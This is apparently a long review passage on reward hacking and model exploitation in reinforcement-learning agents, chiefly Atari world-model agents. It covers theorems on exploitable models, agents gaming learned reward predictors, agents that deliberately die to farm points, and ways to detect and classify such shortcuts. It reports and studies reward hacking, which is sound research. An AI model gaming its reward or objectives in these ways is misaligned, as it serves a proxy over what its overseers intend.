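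### Turning a model exploit into a reward hack

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every model exploit can be rewritten as a reward hack. The proof starts with two policies, π and π′, that the model ranks in the wrong order. It counts how often each policy takes each action in each situation in the real game, giving later visits less weight, and defines a new reward as the count for π′ minus the count for π.

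This reward is positive for whatever π′ does more often than π. Under it, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in their counts, which is always positive. The original reward still ranks π higher, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, as the game and the model did.

Some reward errors have effects that no error in predicting the next screen could reproduce. Suppose a game is meant to award one point each time the player presses fire, whatever is on the screen, but mistakenly awards it for pressing left. "Always fire" is better than "always left" under the intended reward but worse under the mistaken one, so this is a reward hack. Mispredicting the next screen couldn't cause this reversal, because the points don't depend on the screen.

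### Why some reversal nearly always exists

According to the main theorem, an imperfect model is exploitable whenever the available policies include some policy together with all slight changes to its action probabilities. The exceptions are when the model ranks every policy exactly as the real game does, and when all policies earn the same return in the model or in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, the Doom model came close to giving every policy the same return, so it was barely exploitable in this sense, but it was also useless for training.

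The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Unless the return in the real game and the return in the model rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. That change and its reverse produce two policies, and the one with the higher return in the real game has the lower return in the model.

If the directions agree throughout even a small region, they must agree everywhere, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. All policies then have the same ranking in the game and in the model.

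The result also holds if the agent considers only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies close to the best. The harm is limited in the second case, because if every policy under consideration scores within two points of the best in the real game, picking the wrong one lowers the score by at most two points.

Skalse and colleagues found that, for a finite set of policies and under mild conditions, there is always an unhackable reward that differs non-trivially from the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their theorem and shows that the same conditions do not guarantee a similar result for learned models.

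### A reversal with two policies

A simplified version of a construction in the same paper shows how a small error can reverse the ranking of two policies. A player earns one point for every step spent in a treasure room. In the real game, holding left keeps the player in the room, while holding right has a 1% chance at each step of sending the player into an empty corridor with no way back. The learned model mistakenly assigns the 1% risk to holding left instead of right.

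The safe policy has a return of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and the risky one has a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99γ):

| Discount factor γ | Policy | Return in the real game | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always left | 10 | 9.17 |
| 0.9 | Always right | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | Always left | 100 | 50.25 |
| 0.99 | Always right | 50.25 | 100 |

An agent trained in this model holds the joystick to the right. With γ = 0.9, this mistake reduces its return by about 8%. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses nearly half its return, even though the model is just as accurate, because it gives weight to many more of the steps it might spend in the corridor.

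### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also asks when a model can be trusted not to produce large ones. A game and a model are ε-exploitable if they disagree about two policies and both differences in return are greater than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes for any action in any situation. In the treasure room, δ is 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is at most:

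H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this limit, called the safe horizon, is ½ × (2 + 20), or 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of 10 steps, which is just within the limit, and the gap in the table is indeed less than one point. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps, which is far outside it.

DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps, and STORM's 0.985 gives 67. Ruling out any reversal larger than a tenth of the maximum return would require DreamerV3's model to misplace at most about 1/3,000 of the probability for any action, and STORM's at most about 1/600. Two hours of play can hardly produce a model that accurate in every situation. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes that the agent sees the game's complete state, while Atari agents see only the screen.

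Shorter horizons may make a policy less sensitive to errors in the model. SimPLe worked slightly better with a discount factor of 0.95 than with 0.99, and Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the lower value tolerates the model's imperfections better. However, they considered the discount factors they tried roughly equal.

Only experiments can show how often agents exploit their models and how much this lowers their scores, because the theorems don't measure either. A reversal may involve two terrible policies that training would never produce, or two good ones whose scores differ by a fraction of a point. The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent well outside it may still do fine. The theorems also assume a fixed model, but most Atari agents keep retraining theirs.

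### Five world models in Pong

Lu and colleagues tested how well five agents' world models simulate Pong when a policy other than the agent's own is playing. They let a model-free policy trained in the real game choose the actions in each model for up to 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. The ball bounced wrongly off the paddle in TWISTER's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's actions.

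When the agents' original policies were in control, the same models produced games that looked consistent. This suggests that each model is reliable mainly for play like that in its training data, and that a new policy can easily play differently.

Policies trained from scratch inside the frozen models of DIAMOND, TWISTER and Simulus did far worse in real Pong than the original agents, as did those trained inside STORM's and DreamerV3's. DIAMOND's original agent scored 19.7 and the new policy −9.6. The corresponding scores were 17.7 and −13.3 for TWISTER, and 20.8 and −11.6 for Simulus.

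The researchers repeated this test in all 26 Atari 100k games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken too long to test. Of the 104 new policies, 93 scored lower than the original agent, four tied and seven scored higher. Results for the same agent could vary widely between games. Simulus's new policy for Freeway scored 30.8, close to the original agent's 31.6, but its new policy for Kangaroo scored 0 in every test game, compared with 8,220 for the original.

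Lu and colleagues report only real scores, not the returns the new policies earned inside the models, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from model exploitation.

STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 of the 26 games. One of these was Crazy Climber, where random play scores more than 10,000. A policy that does so much worse than random play is probably repeating some useless action. STORM's model may have caused this without offering any false reward. If actions make little difference in the model, the policy can't learn which ones are good, much as in the Doom model whose monsters never fired.

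### Harmless and harmful errors in SimPLe

Some errors in a world model are obvious to a person but hardly affect the policy. In SimPLe's models of Pong and Bowling, the ball sometimes split in two. In Kung Fu Master, the model produced the wrong number of opponents. Kaiser and colleagues found that policies trained in these models could still play the real games.

Other errors removed information the agent needed. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, bullets are so small that they tended to vanish from the model. The model also struggled in Private Eye, where the whole scene changes as the player moves between locations. The researchers name Bank Heist as the only game in which SimPLe did no better than random play. Its whole maze also changes when the player drives to another city, which may have caused the same difficulty, though the researchers don't make this connection.

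Imagined rollouts of 25 and 50 steps worked about equally well, and rollouts of 100 steps worked only slightly worse. But in Seaquest, results were much worse with 1,000-step rollouts that did not start from randomly chosen moments of real play. Starting from real screens limits how far the policy can drift into situations that exist only in the model.

SimPLe's policies may also have relied on errors in the model. In the final tests, the agents did best when they chose their actions with some randomness, and often scored lower when they always took the most probable action. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that always taking the most probable action may make a policy more vulnerable to the model's imperfections, but they did not test this explanation. Randomness can also help by freeing an agent that is stuck against a wall.

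### Learned rewards that agents hacked

The clearest evidence from Atari concerns model-free agents, which learn without a world model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained such agents on rewards that a separate network predicted from the screen. The agents never received the game's score.

This network learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to A and B, the network's probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is:

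eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the annotator's choices. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, which let the researchers check the predicted reward against the true one.

Normally, the annotator judged clips of the agent's latest play throughout training. For one test, the researchers took the reward predictor from their most successful run in each of nine games, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose predictor kept learning. The new agents' predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed.

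These curves come from only one training run per game, but they are more convincing than the Pong results because they show both the predicted and the real reward. The agents exploited a learned reward in the real game, not a world model. But world models like DreamerV3's also contain a reward predictor, and a policy could exploit it in the same way.

Ibarz and colleagues point to two weaknesses of their reward predictor. A comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is, so 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The predictor was also less accurate over short periods than over long ones, and in some games an agent can take advantage of badly timed rewards. For example, if the predictor gave a reward for approaching a jewel instead of picking it up, an agent could earn the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

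DreamerV3's reward predictor has an easier task, because it trains on the actual reward at every stored step. It should therefore be harder to exploit, at least in situations similar to those in the replay buffer.

### Imagined and real reward in AntMaze

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, measured how far DreamerV3's imagined rewards exceeded real ones. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and rarely receives any reward. This is not an Atari game, and the study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. These are averages over five seeds, with the ratio calculated from the other two columns:

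| Real steps | Imagined reward | Reward in the replay buffer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

Khassanov reports that the ratio reaches about 50 at 500,000 steps, but it was already 50 at 100,000. The absolute gap grew from 0.098 to 1.47 between those points. An imagined reward above the replay average isn't always an error, because the replay buffer includes the agent's weaker early play as well as its current play. But this agent's return in tests stayed below 0.05, so it was not playing much better than it had in the old data.

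Over the same period, the difference between the codes the model predicted and those its encoder produced shrank from 0.65 to 0.15. By this measure the model was becoming more accurate, even as its rewards became less realistic. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and real reward stayed below 0.05. If the result carries over to Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, should be more at risk than Pong, where they are frequent.

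This gap does not always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead with its learned model and revises the plan at every step. In Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns were close in all three seeds. The researchers think the short horizon and constant replanning probably helped, but caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

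### When real play corrects the model

When an agent pursues a false reward in the real game, it doesn't receive the reward. Training the world model on that failure removes the policy's incentive to pursue it again. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the Doom agent's model only once, so it was never corrected this way. For harder tasks, they recommended alternating between real play and model training.

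Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested how much this correction matters to DreamerV3. They used 31 tasks, mostly simulated robot control and some from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They compared an "active" agent, which trained normally, with a "tandem" agent that received the same training data in the same order but started with different random network values and never collected its own data.

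In a simple maze, the active agent reached the goal but the tandem agent did not. Places along the active agent's final route appeared in the data a median of 650 times, compared with only 37 for the tandem agent's route. The tandem agent had learned to go where it had little data, and nothing in its training could correct this. Tandem agents also did worse in many of the other tasks.

A bad world model was only part of the problem, because agents that trained without playing still tended to do worse than the active agent when Chen and colleagues gave them an equivalent world model. But an agent that could play the game to collect new data when its model's errors were high matched the active agent after adding only 6% to its original dataset.

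Even very long rollouts can work with regular corrections. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy for a ten-hero battle game. The policy trained only on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, nearly a hundred times as long as DreamerV3's rollouts. The researchers kept retraining the world model on the policy's newest real games. They also kept the policy close to the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won in the real game. The policy won 70% of its real games on one of the two sides, although its world model predicted the health of heroes and towers less accurately than an assumption of no change would have.

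The evidence from Pong is mixed. When Lu and colleagues froze the world models at the end of normal training and let the agents continue training, DIAMOND's final score fell from 20.8 to 11.4 and TWISTER's from 21.0 to 8.8. For both agents, freezing the model halfway through normal training reduced the score less, even though the model had seen less data by then. Each condition was run only once, so this may be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that fresher data always helps.

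Real play doesn't always correct the model's errors. DreamerV3 collected new data throughout the AntMaze experiment, yet the gap kept growing. This is puzzling, because each real visit to a place with a false reward should have lowered the prediction. Perhaps the robot could reach those places only in the model's simulated rollouts, so it never collected data showing that they held no reward. More data also won't help if the model can't represent a detail such as a tiny bullet.

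New data doesn't help if it rewards the wrong thing. The human annotators Ibarz and colleagues used in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More labels from the same people would only have reinforced this behavior.

Errors that make a good behaviour look bad may be the hardest to correct, because the agent avoids the behaviour that would expose them. In one failed run of Freeway, SimPLe's chicken walked to the second lane and waited there for a car to hit it. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that in such runs the agent stopped exploring too early and so learned a poor model in which, for example, the chicken vanished when it went too far up the road. An agent with this model has no reason to cross, and unless it crosses by accident, it never collects the data needed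 to correct the model.

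## Why agents give up lives or destroy themselves

A hit in Freeway only knocks the chicken back, so SimPLe's chicken lost only time when it waited in the road for a car. In many other Atari games, the agent would lose a life by making the same mistake. Several agents have still learned self-destructive actions, which lose a life the agent could have kept.

An agent's loss of a life or self-destruction can have four different causes. Dying may earn more reward than staying alive. Dying may carry no penalty, so even a small benefit makes it worthwhile. The agent's world model may wrongly predict that it will survive a fatal action. The agent may also die through random actions or poor control, without preferring death. Only a false prediction of survival requires a learned model, and the best-known examples of self-destruction come from agents without one.

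### When dying pays

An agent that maximises its return should give up a life whenever:

r + V(after death) > V(staying alive)

- r is the reward that the fatal action itself brings.
- V(after death) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from its remaining lives. On the last life it is 0.
- V(staying alive) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes the best safe action instead.

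Both values depend on how well the agent plays, so dying can be the better choice for a weak player but not for a strong one. One example is Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player along a desert road. According to *OCAtari* (2023), which documents the rules of many Atari games, the player has three lives and can lose them to trucks, land mines, cliffs and the coyote, among other hazards. The player scores points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote.

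*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a model-free agent that learns to exploit Level 1 by dying at a precise moment, which makes the game repeat part of the level. The agent earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

Suppose the repeated stretch is worth 1,000 points and the agent would collect only 300 on Level 2. Dying is then worth 700 points more than staying alive, even though the fatal action itself earns nothing. With practice, the agent might become able to collect 1,500 points on Level 2, which would make staying alive the better choice, but it gets little practice there while it keeps dying on Level 1. Saunders and colleagues think a human player would never get stuck this way.

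The agent's response to attempts to keep it alive is good evidence that it died to gain points. When the researchers trained a second network to block fatal actions on Level 1, deaths became rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, and its death rate rose almost to that of an unblocked agent.

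In Q\*bert, one of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved, which had no learned model, learned to jump to its death repeatedly. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) says that the player starts with three lives and loses one on touching a purple enemy. After gathering some points, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned the agent points, and the agent then repeated the process.

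Two accounts differ on why the agent didn't run out of lives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that it lost a life with each jump but got enough points for the enemy to earn an extra life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolved programs, reports that the game did not count the jump as a lost life, and calls this a known bug. Both presumably describe the same experiment, since the collection's limit of 100,000 frames equals Chrabaszcz and colleagues' limit of 25,000 steps at four frames each.

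The difference affects how to classify the behaviour. If the agent replaced its lost lives by scoring points, it found a strategy within the rules, which it could repeat only as long as each cycle scored about enough points for an extra life. If the game never took a life, the agent exploited a bug, and its jump was not strictly self-destructive. A record of the life counter would show which explanation is right.

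The training method suited this kind of discovery because it counted later points as much as earlier ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let each episode run through all the lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning several of them.

### Ending training at a lost life

Many researchers instead treat each lost life as the end of the episode during training. V(after death) is then always 0, so dying has the higher value only if r is greater than V(staying alive). In the Road Runner example, the agent would compare 0 with 300, so it should stay alive.

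The rule can also reverse the better choice in Bank Heist. Suppose a stick of dynamite would destroy a police car for 50 points but also kill the player, who has a spare life. Play after the restart is worth 180 points, and staying alive is worth 200:

| Training episode ends | Value of the blast | Value of staying alive | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the game is over | 50 + 180 = 230 | 200 | Blast |
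| At each lost life | 50 | 200 | Stay alive |

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that the rule naturally makes agents averse to risk. The rule also often helps them learn. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), researchers trained the model-free agent DQN with and without the rule. With it, the agent improved much faster in Breakout and did better throughout training in Seaquest. Losing a life is the best policy in Road Runner, at least for an agent that plays Level 2 badly, although the researchers found it hard to imagine any such situation.

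Machado and colleagues acknowledge that agents often struggle to learn that losing a life matters when only the end of the game counts. But they recommend against the rule because it uses game-specific information and can make agents play worse. *Dopamine* (2018), the paper that introduced the software library of that name, found that the rule helped in some of the simpler games. It attributes the harm in other games to the agent's inability to learn the true consequences of losing a life. The rule prevents self-destruction by teaching the agent something false about the game, so in the dynamite example the agent turns down 230 points for 200.

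The details of the rule also vary. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) distinguishes between resetting the game after a lost life and only telling the learning algorithm that the episode has ended. In the second case, the game continues and the agent still sees its later parts. The paper tests agents with and without this life information and concludes that their results are not comparable.

In a world-model agent, the rule for ending an episode determines what the continuation predictor learns to treat as the end of play. STORM's training data mark every lost life as an end, so nothing after a death should count towards its imagined return, and STORM should be unable to learn the Road Runner exploit. A world-model agent that trains until the game is over could learn it, but an imagined rollout of about a second is probably too short to include both the death and the points that follow, so the critic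 would have to carry the value of those points back across the restart.

### When dying costs nothing

Atari scores don't normally include a penalty for losing a life. Losing one only leaves the agent less time to score points at the end of the game, and discounting gives those later points very little weight.

Suppose each life lasts one minute, or 900 decisions, and an agent with five lives gives up one at the start. It loses the fifth minute of play, which would have begun 3,600 decisions later. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away keeps about 0.002% of its value. If the agent has only two lives, the lost minute would have begun 900 decisions later, and a reward at that distance keeps about 7% of its value. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving up any life but the last barely reduces the agent's discounted return.

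*First return, then explore* reports that policy-based Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or to return to the entrance of a room more quickly. The paper attributes this to the absence of any penalty for losing a life. This version of Go-Explore has no world model, and it returns to places in its archive by using a trained policy instead of restoring the emulator.

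Other parts of the design probably encouraged the behaviour. The policy received a reward of 1 for each intermediate place it reached on its route and 3 for the last, plus a clipped version of the game's own reward. The archive identified a place by its room, position, level and the keys the player held, but not by the number of lives left. It could replace a stored route with a shorter one, so a route that saved time by losing a life could replace a longer route that kept the life.

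A bug in the Arcade Learning Environment, absent from the original game, stops the player from advancing to the next level on the last life. The agent often reached the treasure room at the end of the level on its last life and could go no further. With a discount factor of 0.99, it had little reason to save a life early in the level for use at the end.

The researchers responded by ending the episode at the first death. Under this rule the agent averaged 97,728 points, far above typical human scores, so it did not need to sacrifice lives to play well.

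It is debatable whether spending lives this way counts as reward hacking. The agent was still trying to get through the rooms, and a person in a hurry might use spare lives the same way. In Road Runner, by contrast, the agent died to avoid making progress.

Dying can also carry no penalty for a curiosity agent, which earns reward for its own prediction errors. The experiments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) hid the end-of-episode signal from such agents because it can reveal a lot about the real objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, death is just another event, which the agent avoids "only if it is boring". The agent therefore has a reason to stay alive if dying returns it to a starting screen it already predicts well, but a reason to die if what follows stays unpredictable.

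### How the sign of the rewards matters

A seemingly harmless change to its rewards can also make an agent prefer death. Suppose an agent can end the game now or play on for 100 steps with an average reward of 0.5 per step. Without discounting, playing on is worth 50 and ending the game is worth 0. If a researcher subtracts 1 from every reward, playing on is worth −50, so ending the game, which is still worth 0, becomes the better choice.

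Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the return of long games more than that of short ones. If games never ended, it would lower every policy's return by the same amount and wouldn't change which policy is best.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that a return-maximising agent treats it exactly like being stuck forever in a state with zero reward. They then consider an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and has an action that would certainly kill it at once:

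- If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action.
- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes the fatal action.

The proof is that the fatal action has a value of 0, which is less than any positive value and greater than any negative one.

The theorem assumes that death is final and that the fatal action earns nothing. The examples from Road Runner and Q\*bert don't contradict it, because play continues after the death in Road Runner and the jump earns points in Q\*bert.

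Atari scores rarely go down, so the theorem suggests that agents trained on them should usually avoid ending the game. But researchers sometimes use a wrapper that adds a small penalty for each step to make an agent hurry, and this can create a game exploit. If an agent expects to earn 60 more points over 100 steps and the penalty is 1 point per step, playing on is worth −40, so the agent does better to lose its remaining lives as fast as it can.

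### When the model predicts survival

A world-model agent can also kill its player because its model wrongly predicts that the player will survive. Suppose the player in Bank Heist is on the last life. Dynamite would earn 50 points and kill the player, while staying alive is worth 200, so the agent should avoid the blast. But if its model predicts that the player will survive, the agent may count the 200 points on top of the 50 and use the dynamite.

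The agent's estimate depends on c, the probability of survival according to the continuation predictor. If the model also predicts that play after the blast would be worth 200, the imagined value of the blast is:

50 + 0.997 × c × 200

| Predicted chance of survival | Imagined value of the blast | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Stay alive |
| 0.5 | 149.7 | Stay alive |
| 0.75 | 199.6 | Stay alive, by less than a point |
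| 0.9 | 229.5 | Blast |

Through model exploitation, the agent makes the wrong choice and loses 150 points whenever the model predicts a chance of survival above about 0.75. A smaller reward would require a larger prediction error. If the dynamite earned only 10 points, the model would have to predict a chance of survival above about 0.95.

The number of lives could easily cause this kind of error. If training episodes run until the game is over, play continues after the player's first three deaths in Bank Heist, and only the fourth ends the episode. If fatal blasts were equally common on each life, play would continue after three in four of them, so a continuation predictor that does not use the lives display would predict a 0.75 chance of survival even on the last life. That is almost exactly the probability at which the agent should switch to the blast.

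The model can learn to use the on-screen display of remaining lives, but it may fail to because the display takes up few pixels. If the training data mark every lost life as the end of play, as STORM's do, the model doesn't need the display to predict whether play ends.

If the model wrongly predicts that the agent will survive an action, real play should correct the error fairly quickly, because the agent takes the action and dies. The error could last much longer if the model wrongly predicts death, because the agent then avoids the action that would disprove it.

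Martin and colleagues show that an idealised agent that cannot restart becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. Only dying could provide evidence of the danger, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Atari agents avoid this problem because they die thousands of times and can learn from the records of those deaths. An agent trained only on recordings in which nobody dies would not have this advantage.

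None of the Atari experiments described here measured how often a world model predicted survival after a fatal action. Barsainyan and colleagues report neither the accuracy of survival predictions nor the number of deaths for DreamerV3 and STORM in Bank Heist, so it is unknown whether either agent ever made this mistake. Early deaths, difficulty finding banks, or both could explain STORM's score of 43.10 points with hidden city blocks.

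The closest measured case is Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which survived far longer in its low-temperature model than in the real game. But it died because it had never learned to dodge, not because it gave up its life for a reward.

### Death by noise or poor control

Barsainyan and colleagues replaced 30% of the agent's actions in Bank Heist with random ones. To prevent accidents with dynamite, they drew these from only the first ten of the 18 actions.

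A rough calculation shows why they were concerned. Half of the 18 actions press the fire button, which drops dynamite. If the replacement happens once per decision, choosing randomly from all 18 would press the button on 15% of decisions, or more than twice a second. In the environment's standard numbering, only one of the first ten actions presses it, so choosing randomly from those ten would press it on 3% of decisions, or about once every two seconds.

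The restriction shows that dynamite is a hazard in this game, but it doesn't show that either agent had learned to prefer death. Random exploration creates the same hazard on a smaller scale. Because 1% of DreamerV3's actions are random, it should press the fire button by accident about once every 13 seconds, although most of the resulting dynamite drops need not be fatal.

An agent can also die without taking any random actions, because it hasn't learned to deal with a danger. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface for oxygen. Most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because they did not respond to the lack of oxygen. They gained nothing by running out of oxygen, but this way of playing still scored far higher than random play, and the researchers think it was difficult to evolve anything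 better from there.

Forgetting can make an agent repeat a mistake it had already learned to avoid. Saunders and colleagues penalised a model-free agent in Pong whenever it tried to move its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. These are the average numbers of attempts per episode:

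| | Agent keeps learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent samples its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so the researchers attribute the problem to forgetting. Once the agent avoids the forbidden area, it no longer receives the penalty that taught it to stay away. An agent could forget that an action is fatal in the same way. DreamerV3 should be less prone to this on Atari 100k because its replay buffer keeps the early deaths.

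### Telling the causes apart

Viewers often can't tell from a video why an agent died. A car that blows itself up looks the same whether the agent did it for the points, predicted that it would survive, or pressed the button by accident.

A more reliable test would compare the fatal action with a safe one in the real game. Researchers can restore the emulator to the moment before a death, as the original Go-Explore does when it explores. They could then play on many times from both actions, using the agent's own policy, and compare the average returns. They would also need to record the action the policy chose, whether noise replaced it and, for a world-model agent, the predicted chance of survival. These are the results to expect:

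| Cause | Real return of the fatal action | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dying pays | Clearly higher than that of the safe action | Deaths become more common as the score rises |
| Dying costs nothing | About the same or slightly higher | The agent gives up spare lives but protects its last one |
| Model predicts survival | Lower | The predicted chance of survival is high just before the death |
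| Noise | Lower | The policy gave the fatal action a low probability, or noise replaced its choice |
| Poor control | Lower | The agent dies even without random actions, and the score does not benefit |

Whether an agent gains by giving up a life depends on its discount factor. Suppose the player in Bank Heist is on the last life and can either take 50 points in a fatal blast or wait ten seconds for 200 points. After discounting, the 200 points are worth about 127 to DreamerV3 but only about 21 to STORM, so STORM does better by taking the 50 points and dying, even if its model is perfect. A researcher who looked only at the undiscounted score would mistake this for poor control or a faulty prediction.

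The causes can also overlap. An agent may first die by accident, discover that the restart increases its reward, and then learn to die on purpose. Saunders and colleagues saw this change in their training curves for Road Runner. Before the agent found its second way to exploit the game, the death rate rose briefly several times and the reward fell each time, whereas the later deaths came with a high reward. The researchers concluded that the early deaths were not part of the exploit.

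Barsainyan and colleagues' software includes a setting, which they did not use in their experiments, that turns the dynamite the player drops in Bank Heist into duds. This setting could help explain deaths by dynamite. If training continues with duds, an agent that had been dropping dynamite to destroy police cars should gradually stop, while an agent that had been dropping it by accident would have no reason to change.

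## Detecting shortcuts and preventing them

Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether an agent plays well or has found a shortcut. Replaying the moments before a death helps explain why an agent dies, but many shortcuts, such as DreamerV3's repeated city changes in Bank Heist, don't cause the agent to lose a life. Researchers need other measures to find those shortcuts, and none of these measures catches everything.

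### What each measure shows

Watching the agent play can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, as it did with the StarCraft II teams that ran out of their area. But a viewer can easily miss an exploit that works only some of the time. The evolved Q\*bert agent triggered its bug in 8 of 30 episodes, so someone who watched three episodes would have had nearly a 40% chance of missing it.

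Researchers also use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) warn in *HackAtari* that these maps can mislead. The maps show which objects matter to the agent, but not how it uses them. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball even when it mostly follows the opponent's paddle.

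Measuring maze coverage in Bank Heist showed that the curiosity agent explored less as its score rose. However, a skilled agent that takes short routes also covers less of the maze, so low coverage alone does not show reward hacking. Coverage also grows with episode length, so a fair comparison needs equal playing time.

The most useful measure of city changing is probably the number of crossings per bank robbed. An agent that robs nine banks in each city makes about 0.11 crossings per bank. If only one crossing in five brings a bank within reach, an agent that relies on crossing makes five per bank. A difference that large would be obvious even with three seeds. The ratio wouldn't show whether the agent crosses for banks, for fuel or to escape the police.

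Death counts are most informative next to the score, because the count alone can't separate deliberate deaths from clumsy ones.

Researchers can also measure how far the return an agent imagines in its world model exceeds its real return. Both figures should come from the same policy, starting states, number of steps and discount factor. Khassanov's AntMaze comparison with the replay buffer did not meet this standard.

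A large gap shows that the model is too optimistic about what the agent does now. It doesn't show that the agent chose the wrong behaviour, as these invented returns illustrate:

| | Behaviour A, real | Behaviour A, in the model | Behaviour B, real | Behaviour B, in the model | Agent's choice | Gap for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 150 | 80 | 130 | A | 50 |
| Second model | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 | B | 0 |

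The first model greatly overestimates returns but still leads the agent to the right choice. The second predicts the return of B perfectly but still causes model exploitation, because it underestimates the return of A. To detect this error, researchers have to measure the return of behaviour that the agent avoids. The gap between predicted and actual return should also be near zero once the model has learned a game exploit, because the exploit earns real reward.

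### Sorting a suspect behaviour

A suspect policy needs another policy to compare it with, because model exploitation means ranking two behaviours in the wrong order. The second policy could come from a training run that plays as intended, or it could be the same policy with the suspect action blocked. Researchers can then sort the behaviour in three steps:

1. Play both policies in the real game with all the wrappers used in training, and compare their discounted training rewards. If the suspect policy earns more, go to step 2. If it earns less, go to step 3.
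2. Play both policies in the unmodified game and compare their scores. If the suspect policy still does better, it exploits a rule or bug in the game, or it simply plays well. If it loses its advantage, the likely cause is a wrapper flaw.
3. Run both policies in the world model from the same starting situations. If the model ranks the suspect policy higher, this is model exploitation. If the model also ranks it lower, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in random actions or unfinished training.

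A wrapper flaw is also a game exploit, but researchers can repair it in their own code. The treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge passes steps 1 and 2. The Bowling agent that avoided strikes passes step 1 but fails step 2, because avoiding strikes has no advantage without reward clipping. The tricks that stopped the monsters from firing in the Doom model fail step 1 and succeed in step 3.

Step 2 can give a false result if the wrapper changes the picture, since a policy may fail in the unmodified game only because the screen looks unfamiliar. Researchers can check for this by training a new agent without the wrapper. If the wrapper changes only the reward, they can avoid the problem by recording both the raw score and the training reward in the same episodes.

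Step 3 is the least reliable for shortcuts with delayed rewards, because short rollouts miss those rewards and long ones accumulate errors. If the rollout ends with the critic's estimate, errors in the critic can be mistaken for errors in the model.

The comparison policy also matters. In Bank Heist with hidden city blocks, DreamerV3's policy easily passes step 1 against STORM's, but STORM had barely learned to score. A better comparison would be a DreamerV3 policy trained in a version that makes crossing unprofitable and then tested in the original one.

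### Changing the game

Researchers can also investigate a shortcut by removing something it may depend on. The Atari games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black.

Finding the right memory cell can take some work. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells. If researchers overwrite one of them, the game restores it at the next step, so they have to change the other.

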